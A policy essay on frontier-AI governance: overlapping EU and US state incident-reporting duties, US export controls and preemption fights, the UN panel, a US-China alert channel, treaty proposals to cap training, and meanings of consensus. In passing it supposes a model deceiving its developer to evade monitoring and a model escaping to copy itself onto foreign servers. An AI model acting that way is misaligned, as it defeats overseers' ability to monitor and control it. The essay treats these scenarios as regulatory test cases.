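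The fines in the table are not automatic. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer only after finding that it acted intentionally or negligently and hearing its side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The two state laws require every frontier developer to report, but only those with revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so.

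### When one report is enough

One document could satisfy all three governments in this case. The developer would provide everything the EU code requires, then explain why the incident meets the state definition and say whether it involved internal use of the model. It would still have to file three times, because none of these authorities has to accept a report made to another. New York's deadline would in practice determine the timing of all three filings, so the developer would send the document to each office by nine o'clock on Thursday. It could file before it knew all the facts, because both states accept corrections and the code allows a developer to note what it does not yet know.

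The reporting duties differ if thieves copy the model's weights and nobody has been hurt so far. Under the EU code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer has five days to report it. The developer need not tell either state, because the state definitions cover stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

If the model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside any test and in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, both states require a report even when nobody is harmed. The EU probably does not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's definition of an incident is based mainly on harm that has already happened. The code asks for data on near misses, but only as part of a report on an actual incident.

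*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes another case that is hard to classify, a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. The breach falls well below California's threshold for a catastrophe. It might count as serious harm to health under the EU's AI Act, but the Act gives developers no measurable test of seriousness.

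A company of this size can easily fill in three forms, but it is harder to decide within three days, on poor evidence, which legal definitions an event meets. The public may lose more than the company does, because no single office is sure to receive reports of every kind of incident. Even within the EU, reports on high-risk products go to national authorities and reports on the most capable models go to the AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that nobody has a mandate to combine these reports.

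### How many governments regulate models?

Many governments have written about general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks, but far fewer have the power to give a developer orders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It covers places chosen because they host no frontier developer but have some influence as markets or rule-makers, among them the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. France and Canada have developers of their own, Mistral AI and Cohere, but both companies' estimated compute is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

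The researchers read laws, guidance, national strategies and proposals, and coded each provision separately. They looked for rules on four subjects: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Where they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule, they recorded that too. As of 30 July 2026:

- Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, and eleven had something on all four. Only five had more than one provision on each.
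- Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.
- About three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.
- Bans dealt with what people do with a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do.
- Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding duty for developers to evaluate their models.

The 22% figure is low partly because the count includes strategies and proposals, which are not binding. The count also gives a vague sentence in a strategy the same weight as a duty backed by a large fine. The study is a working paper, and its dataset is still changing.

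The last finding matters most for developers, and it does not depend on how provisions are counted. It suggests that the rules an American frontier developer must reconcile come mainly from the EU, a few US states and the US federal government. The overlap could grow, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample, but for now most of these countries have too little binding law on models to conflict with other countries' laws. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* similarly concludes that the vast majority of the world's AI use falls outside any incident reporting scheme.

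### Does the Brussels effect work for models?

A country without a frontier developer can still influence one by setting conditions for access to its market. The EU has the strongest powers of this kind, and the Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market wherever the developer is based, according to The Next Web.

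The Brussels effect would extend this influence, because companies would apply EU rules in places where nobody requires them. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments about whether this will happen with AI. Christoph (2026) doubts it, because an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to its European customers. In contrast, when the EU tightened its data protection law, firms had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had no reason to maintain a weaker system elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules might require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code becomes a worldwide baseline for companies that sign it, because its safety measures already apply to the model and adapting the model for each market would cost too much.

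Both could be right about different duties. A developer can send an incident report to Brussels and to nobody else. A safeguard that the developer trains into the model is expensive to remove for other markets. Filters that run alongside the model fall in between, because a company can switch them on or off by region. The EU is therefore more likely to influence how a developer trains its models than what it tells the public or regulators in other countries.

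The evidence so far is thin. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Their signatures show that they accept these rules in Europe, but not that they apply them elsewhere. Comparing the same model's safeguards inside and outside the EU would be a much better test.

The effect also depends on whether developers expect the Commission to use its powers. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They warned that the office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to study where the technology was heading. Schwab and colleagues discuss the sceptic Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. A developer could also respond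 to strict rules by releasing its models in Europe late or not at all.

Laws also spread when other governments copy them, as New York did with California's. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's, and that legislators then won back some stricter terms. The 72-hour deadline from New York's original bill survived. Because New York copied California's text, the two states define an incident the same way, but the developer in the Lyon case still has two deadlines.

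### What export controls can do

A developer's home government can affect other countries more directly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. According to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reasons.

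The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers (Day, 2026, *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI*), presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirmed the shutdown within hours. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

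Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, calls the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They took effect far faster than market access rules, which usually leave time for requests, evaluations and hearings. But only a government with authority over the supplier can impose such controls, and customers abroad have no vote on them. European businesses that relied on the models lost access to them for 18 days because of a decision in Washington.

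A similar order could now put a developer in breach of EU law. Since August, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can fine a developer that refuses. If the US government barred all foreign nationals from the model, letting European officials test it would break the American order. The developer might argue that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent, or it might withdraw the model from Europe, but the Commission would not get its evaluation in either case. The two governments could avoid this by exempting official testers, but they would have to agree on the exemption before the next emergency.

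### The American dispute over preemption

Since 2025, the Trump administration has tried several ways to limit state AI laws. Congress considered including a ten-year moratorium on these laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act but dropped the moratorium. CSIS notes that New York's Senate approved RAISE during that debate. In July 2025, the administration proposed in its AI Action Plan that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding.

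An executive order in December 2025 went further by setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the money included broadband funding. The order did not repeal any state law, which a president can't do alone, and Hochul signed RAISE the same month.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where data centres go, and control their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model.

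The rule on development would probably end the central duties in SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, and the recommendations include little to replace them. They call for national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and oppose any new federal rulemaking body for AI, but they include no requirement that developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents or undergo audits. Under this plan, the developer in the Lyon case would have to report to the EU but might have no duty to tell any American authority.

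#### A draft that offers something in return

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan U.S. House draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is a more serious attempt at a trade. It would displace state laws for three years and, in exchange, create federal rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers.

In some respects the draft is stricter than the laws it would displace. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any unauthorised access to a model's weights, any failure of a model's risk controls and any loss of control, even if no one is injured. The theft that the developer could hide from both states would therefore count. The draft also treats companies with revenue above $50 million as frontier developers, whereas the heavier duties in the state laws start at $500 million.

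The draft's audits would also go further, with licensed outside organisations checking both whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. Under the draft, a framework is adequate if it provides enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. But nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so a developer might use optimistic figures for a model's benefits to justify a great deal of risk.

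Democrats won Congress in November, so a bill that only removes state laws now has little chance of passing. Trump would probably veto a strict federal law that left state laws in place. Both sides would need to compromise, as the June discussion draft tries to do, but the new Congress would have to start again with a new bill. Over the next year, the most likely outcome is that RAISE and the Illinois law take effect on time and developers comply with all three states' laws.

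### One national rule or several state rules?

The White House calls AI development "inherently interstate". A developer trains a model once and sells it across the country, so different safety rules in different states make less sense than different rules on, say, zoning. The Lyon case adds the democratic objection that New York's legislators effectively chose the reporting speed for people in Texas, who had no vote on it, and for every other state, because the easiest way for a developer to meet every deadline is to meet the shortest.

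The objection about cost is weaker at present. Although the White House warns against "fifty discordant" standards, only three states have frontier safety laws, and these share most of their definitions and duties. California's SB 53 also promotes uniformity within the state by barring cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It does not apply where federal law preempts it.

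CSIS supports state experiments with different kinds of AI law because the states' experience could help Congress write a better federal one. The most demanding proposals failed and more modest ones passed, which gives Congress some evidence of what legislators and companies will accept.

Comparing states would reveal very little about which laws make models safer. A good experiment compares a group that gets a treatment with one that does not, but the same few companies operate in every state. A developer that investigates an incident within 72 hours for New York will have the facts ready for California, so California's 15-day rule may appear to work well only because New York's exists. Audits in Illinois will likewise affect models that people use everywhere. States can still find out whether a duty is workable, what it costs and whether auditors can do the job.

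State laws also have the advantage of already existing. If Congress overrides them before it has a replacement at least as good, the country loses incident reports and audits while AI is changing fastest.

### Four ways to reduce the conflict

The four main remedies would change the Lyon case in different ways.

| Remedy | What the developer would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Report to one federal office and to the EU | States lose their rules even if the federal rule is weak |
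| Minimum standard | Meet the federal deadline, and New York's if that is shorter | Several deadlines remain |
| Mutual recognition | Report to one authority, which the others accept | Works only if the authorities define incidents in similar ways |
| Shared reporting form | Fill in one form and send it to each authority | Deadlines and definitions still differ |

California and New York have written a limited form of recognition into their laws. An office in each state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it breaks them, it also breaks state law. New York requires the developer to send it a copy of each report when it sends the federal one. Both states must withdraw the designation if the federal rules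 become too weak.

This clause could be useful because the federal document doesn't have to be binding. A federal agency could publish voluntary guidance on reporting without a new law from Congress. If both states designated that guidance, a developer that opted in would face state fines for ignoring it. But the guidance would need a deadline near 72 hours to satisfy New York, and the Trump administration may not want to help enforce state laws it opposes.

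The recognition goes only one way, and neither state can use the clause to designate the other's law or the EU's. A transatlantic version would first have to address the different definitions. If California accepted reports to the EU in place of its own, it might never learn about a model that had deceived its developer.

Shared forms are the easiest remedy, since no government gives up any power. The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents with the most capable models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. For high-risk systems, the Commission wants its approach to match a common reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Sidhu and colleagues have also proposed a template. A form that combined the EU's questions with the states' two extra ones would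 make the Lyon death easy to report.

A form cannot make a developer report something the law does not cover, so governments have to change their definitions, and each could borrow from the others. The states could require developers to report stolen weights before anyone gets hurt, as the EU code does, and the EU could add deception by a model, as the states do. Where "serious" is too vague, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* points to the EU's rules on technology failures in finance, whose thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, a failure of more than 24 hours and losses above €100,000. Such figures would need adjusting for AI, but a developer's staff could apply them on the first day of an emergency.

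## What can international coordination do that national law cannot?

A shared reporting form helps only if some government can make the developer fill it in. Suppose the agent in the Lyon hospital had run on a stolen copy of the model, hosted on servers in a country with no AI law. The thieves would have reported nothing, and French officials could not have inspected the servers without that country's consent.

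International coordination can deal with cases that national law cannot if governments agree to warn each other of dangers, admit foreign inspectors, or limit AI development together when none would do so alone. It can also save almost 200 countries from judging the science separately. So far, it has made the most progress on assessing the science. Coordination on warnings has barely begun, and no agreement yet lets one country check whether a rival is limiting its AI development.

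| Task | Who does it now | Powers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN scientific panel | Publishes reports | Cannot make developers hand over data |
| Common tests and standards | Network of government AI institutes; G7 and OECD reporting process | Compare testing methods; publish companies' answers | Voluntary, and nobody checks the answers |
| Warning of incidents | US–China channel agreed in September 2026 | Would pass on alerts | No public rules on what triggers an alert or what follows it |
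| Limits on development | No international body | None | Only national rules and company promises |
| Verification | No international body | None | No inspectors and no shared register of AI chips |
| Help for states with little capacity | UN agencies and summits; Chinese programmes | Training and appeals for money | Depends on donors |

### Shared evidence and a place to talk

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). The General Assembly resolution that created the panel in August 2025 limits it to civilian AI and calls for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic damage, either on its own or through misuse (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*).

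A negotiator from a small country has no good way to tell whether a frightening claim from an American developer is true. The panel gives every government the same evidence, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But the panel depends on what developers choose to reveal. Although METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, the public did not see most of its best evidence.

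The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created, is the UN's forum for discussing what to do about such evidence. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, but any country can take part, which is unusual. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI estimated that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined none (cited in Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*).

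On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit also considered a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" from Finland's president and Norway's prime minister (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

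Governments are paying attention to AI. At this year's high-level week of the General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so his successor will have to do most of the work. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI institutions at the UN in 2024, they had no interest in anything ambitious and no money for it. He thinks major changes to global institutions usually follow a crisis, as the UN's founding followed the Second World War.

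A declaration within a year seems achievable. Independent oversight is much less likely, because overseers would need access to American developers, and the White House opposes even a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

### Common tests and published answers

Government AI institutes have cooperated in a network since 2024. They compare testing methods, and in 2025 they jointly tested AI agents in several languages. The network's founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

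Most stronger agreements would depend on this work. If British and Japanese testers measure the same model's hacking skill and get very different results, neither government can rely on the other's test, and a treaty limit based on such tests would lead to constant disputes. At the Geneva meeting, Guterres described the hope in a passage quoted by UNRIC: when countries test systems in the same way, "safety travels with the technology". But the network has no right of access to models. Each institute gets only the access that its own country's law or the developer allows, and in the United States that still means voluntary agreements.

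The G7 chose to rely on companies' own disclosures. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, its members agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code, including how they identify risks and handle incidents. It published the first 20 reports that April, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

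The OECD does not check companies' answers to its questionnaire or penalise bad ones. The questionnaire adds little pressure on developers covered by California's SB 53, since they can already be fined for false statements about their safety frameworks. It's more useful for companies not covered by such laws, and for officials who want to compare companies from different countries on the same questions.

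### A hotline without instructions

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese government as referring to "AI incidents". The two terms probably mean the same thing, since Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement.

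On 12 November, the United States and China were still developing a direct channel for alerting each other to superintelligence incidents, and they also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). Five days later, talks due that month had not begun. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models caused serious trouble. But neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

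A model might escape from an American developer's computers and copy itself to servers in China. Chinese engineers could shut down the copies if they knew about them in time, but American officials might hesitate to call, because a warning would reveal a security failure and perhaps help China obtain the model. A duty to report specified events would make the decision to warn China easier. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they added such a duty for certain nuclear accidents.

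A government also can't pass on a warning it never received. California and New York require developers to report critical incidents to state offices, but no federal statute requires them to report these incidents to the federal government. The hotline, though international, would therefore work better if Congress passed an incident reporting law.

### Computing power, training and China's proposals

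A country cannot create expert testers or large data centres by passing a law. Most of the countries the World Internet Conference examined lacked stable arrangements for reporting incidents, so their officials might receive a warning and have nobody qualified to act on it.

Participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies share regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models. They also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks in the Global South. At the launch of the Dialogue, Guterres had named capacity, policy and science as the three pillars of the UN's work on AI. The UN has no power to raise the money, so the pools would depend on donors.

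China has made this kind of help central to its AI diplomacy. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity. In July 2025 the Chinese government published an action plan that treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Neither the plan nor the proposal for the organization included foreign inspections of developers or a limit on training.

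China has an interest in working through the UN because it belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and many of the governments that want affordable AI have a vote at the UN. China's offer of training and data centres may still be good for those governments, but a country can accept it without either side learning anything about how safely Chinese companies develop their most capable models.

### Two designs with penalties

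No current international body can stop a dangerous training run. Texts such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the recent Paris Call do not give any body that power. Two proposals show what enforcement might involve.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and co-authors, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit AI development directly. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival.

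| | Jurisdictional certification | Draft treaty on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to countries that meet minimum standards | Open to all countries; a council, at first only the US and China, governs |
| Main duty | Regulate civilian AI adequately | Ban large training runs and some AI research |
| Checking | The organisation assesses a country's rules and enforcement | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers |
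| Penalties | Loss of access to markets and AI chips | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes |
| Exit | A country that stops complying loses its certificate | 12 months' notice; the country gives up its large AI chip clusters |

### Certifying countries

Certification for AI is modelled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from countries that do it badly. For AI, a new organisation would check whether a country had adequate rules for its developers and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

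The organisation would not need to inspect each company, which should make the scheme easier for governments to accept. Without those inspections, however, a country could pass an assessment while a developer, or the government itself, ran a secret project. The scheme also excludes military AI.

The penalties in an international certification scheme would work far better against small economies than large ones. If the United States lost its certificate, other members would have to stop importing American software and many other products, since AI now helps make a large share of them. Few governments would do that for long. The EU is big enough to lead such a scheme, and countries that want to sell there would have a strong reason to meet the standard. But without American or Chinese support, certification would probably cover most countries but not the two with the most capable models.

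### Limiting development by treaty

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form the treaty's first executive council, which could admit other countries. The council could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body would run the system day to day, and in an emergency its director could tighten the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

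Other countries would have much less say. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them, and any amendment the council agreed on would bind every member. Brazil, for example, might have to follow a rule it had opposed. If it left, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Joining might still be the better choice, because members would get access to AI infrastructure that the coalition denied to outsiders, but countries would be making that choice under pressure.

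The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could keep running their existing models but could give them only limited further training.

#### Counting chips

The checks rely on hardware because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Members would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use and intelligence, and would track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used in AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

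A rough calculation shows why Scher and colleagues chose such a small number. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 chips running at half their maximum speed would need around four years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. An unmonitored cluster of this size is therefore of little use for breaking the ban.

Better algorithms would undermine that calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years it would be 27 times lower, and the same 16 chips could match the banned run in less than two months. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training and better chips, but application-specific work, such as in medicine, could continue.

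The research ban is much harder to verify than the limit on chips because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm. Scher and colleagues would verify it through interviews, checks on where researchers work, and asylum for whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make some monitoring possible. But monitoring scientists would be a serious intrusion, and an authoritarian government could abuse it. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

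#### Who could inspect Washington or Beijing?

A member that suspected a hidden project could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, and could face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

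The draft partly makes up for this weakness. The technical body would have to share everything it learns with both countries, and both would keep their own intelligence operations. A member with credible evidence of a violation could take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to strikes on AI hardware. It would have to try milder measures first unless the matter was urgent. Other members would promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it.

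Such threats might deter a small country. Between the United States and China, carrying them out would mean one nuclear power attacking another, and a written promise is unlikely to prevent retaliation. The treaty would also permit action against countries that never joined it and so never accepted the limit. Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that seem less dangerous to members, such as building switches into chips that would let each country disable the other's, but the draft leaves these out.

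Taiwan complicates international coordination because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the approach used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Their optional staged plan would first build trust through declarations and information exchanges, with secure channels between American and Chinese officials in its second stage. The September hotline would fit in that stage. But the treaty is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, and Amodei already believed in September 2026 that AI was speeding up the development of its successors. If dangerous models already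 exist when the treaty starts, they expect that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive checks.

### How would the limits end?

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty will want to know how it could withdraw and how the parties would know that the limits had done their job. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight cases of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had succeeded. Their exit terms mostly dealt with a country that wanted to leave early.

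Countries can do damage by leaving a treaty early. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited. Both treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, and each government judged for itself whether that had happened.

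Finke and Scher and colleagues recommend quite different terms:

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 years, then agreed conditions, a 2-year extension or an end | Unlimited |
| Who decides when to relax the limits | A new organisation proposes conditions; the members must agree | The council, by consensus |
| Notice before leaving | 4 months | 12 months |
| What a leaver gives up | No special requirement | Large AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

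Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

A twelve-month notice period for withdrawal protects the countries that stay by giving them time to check that a departing member can no longer train dangerous models. Four months might not be enough to locate and disable its chips, though the shorter notice makes signing less frightening. Which matters more depends on whether the main danger comes from a country outside the agreement or from a member planning to cheat. Since the United States and China would both be members, cheating looks like the larger danger, and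 twelve months seems the safer choice.

Conditions for raising the limits are harder to write. Finke wants them to track the real risk and to be clear enough that members can agree when they have been met. A fixed date is clear, but developers could spend the year before it preparing for a burst of training. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that raising the limits is safe, because models under strict limits might be safe when stronger ones were not. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately.

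Technical tests can also be misleading. Finke describes a case in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits after the first result would have been premature.

Finke proposes that a new organisation study the problem for five years while the limits are in force, and propose conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The delay is sensible because members would know more by the end of it. But if they could not agree on conditions or on an extension, the limits would lapse, so a country that wanted to resume the race could do so by refusing to agree. Under the draft treaty, the limits would continue until the council agreed to lift them,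 and a single council member could keep them in place forever. For a danger that might be irreversible, it is better for the limits to stay in force when members disagree, but governments that doubt the danger may refuse to sign on those terms.

### Do governments still have enough power?

All these plans assume that a government can control the developers in its territory. Chesterman questions this in a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, published in October. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, and Chesterman asks who "we" are. Chesterman argues that state authority no longer matches the most important sources of power. Governments make international agreements, but private companies decide which frontier models to build, how fast to build them, which safeguards to use and when to release them.

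The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, illustrates his point. Governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law by 2030, but only "called on" technology companies to respect international human rights. A few companies also control much of the computing power and expertise that regulators would need, and large parts of the economy now depend on those companies' success.

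Governments still control markets and key inputs, as Chesterman largely accepts. American export controls have restricted other countries' access to advanced chips. The developers are also concentrated in a few countries, whose governments can regulate them more easily. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to shut off two of its best models for everyone within hours.

Chesterman answers that such power depends on who holds office. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, and its successor declined to enforce them. But the new administration still had the power to enforce them, even though it chose not to.

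His argument is more convincing about knowledge. Officials can order a company to switch off a model without knowing much about it, but they need to know a great deal to decide whether it is safe enough to release, and most of the people who could tell them work for developers. This is a bigger problem for certification, which relies on national regulators who can judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Few countries have such regulators. The draft treaty relies mainly on counting chips and stopping large training runs, which governments can do without understanding every model.

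National law gives the least leverage over developers to countries that have neither developers nor large markets. If Barbados banned a model, the developer would lose very few sales. If Barbados joined a certification scheme with the EU, the developer of an uncertified model would risk losing a market of hundreds of millions of people.

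## What does consensus-based governance require?

A treaty or certification scheme needs governments to agree, and plans for companies and legislatures also depend on some kind of agreement. People often call all of this consensus, but the word covers very different things, from the overlap CSIS found between nine documents to the veto that the United States and China would each hold under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

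Suppose ten parties are discussing a rule that would bar developers from releasing any model that can break into banks' computers until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. Nine support the rule and one, a developer, opposes it. Whether the ten have reached consensus depends on how they define it.

### Six meanings of consensus

The strictest meaning is unanimity. If everyone has to agree, the developer's refusal defeats the rule.

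In UN practice, consensus is easier to reach. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN commission on international trade law, collected definitions from across the organisation. The Law of the Sea Convention defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection", and the rules of a UN conference on population define it as "general agreement without vote, but not necessarily unanimity". A government that dislikes a text can record its reservations and still let it pass. France did this in 1987 with a draft convention on bills of exchange, which it thought had flaws that would discourage countries from joining. But if any government formally objects or asks for a vote, the body normally has to hold one, whatever the majority prefers. In the example, the developer could end the consensus but would then lose the vote nine to one.

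Technical standards bodies also consider how serious an objection is and who makes it. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, gives the definition from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical standards. The guide defines consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A developer that would have to obey the rule is surely an important interest, so there is no consensus if it keeps objecting to the ban on release. There could still be consensus if it objected only to a minor issue, such as the layout of a form.

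The engineers who write the internet's technical standards accept what they call rough consensus. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a working group must address every objection but need not accommodate it, so the chair can declare rough consensus despite a continuing objection if the group has truly considered it and has a good answer. Five supporters can sometimes have rough consensus against a hundred opponents, and a hundred people do not have it if they ignore a sound technical objection from five. The nine parties could therefore override the developer, but only by answering its argument. If the developer showed that the hacking test could not distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, the nine parties would not have rough consensus.

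Scientific consensus is agreement about what is true. It exists when most researchers who know the evidence have reached the same conclusion, not when a meeting adopts it, and new evidence can undo it. Scientists might all agree that the model can break into banks and still disagree about banning its release, because that decision depends partly on how much risk people should accept. The UN's scientific panel leaves that choice to governments.

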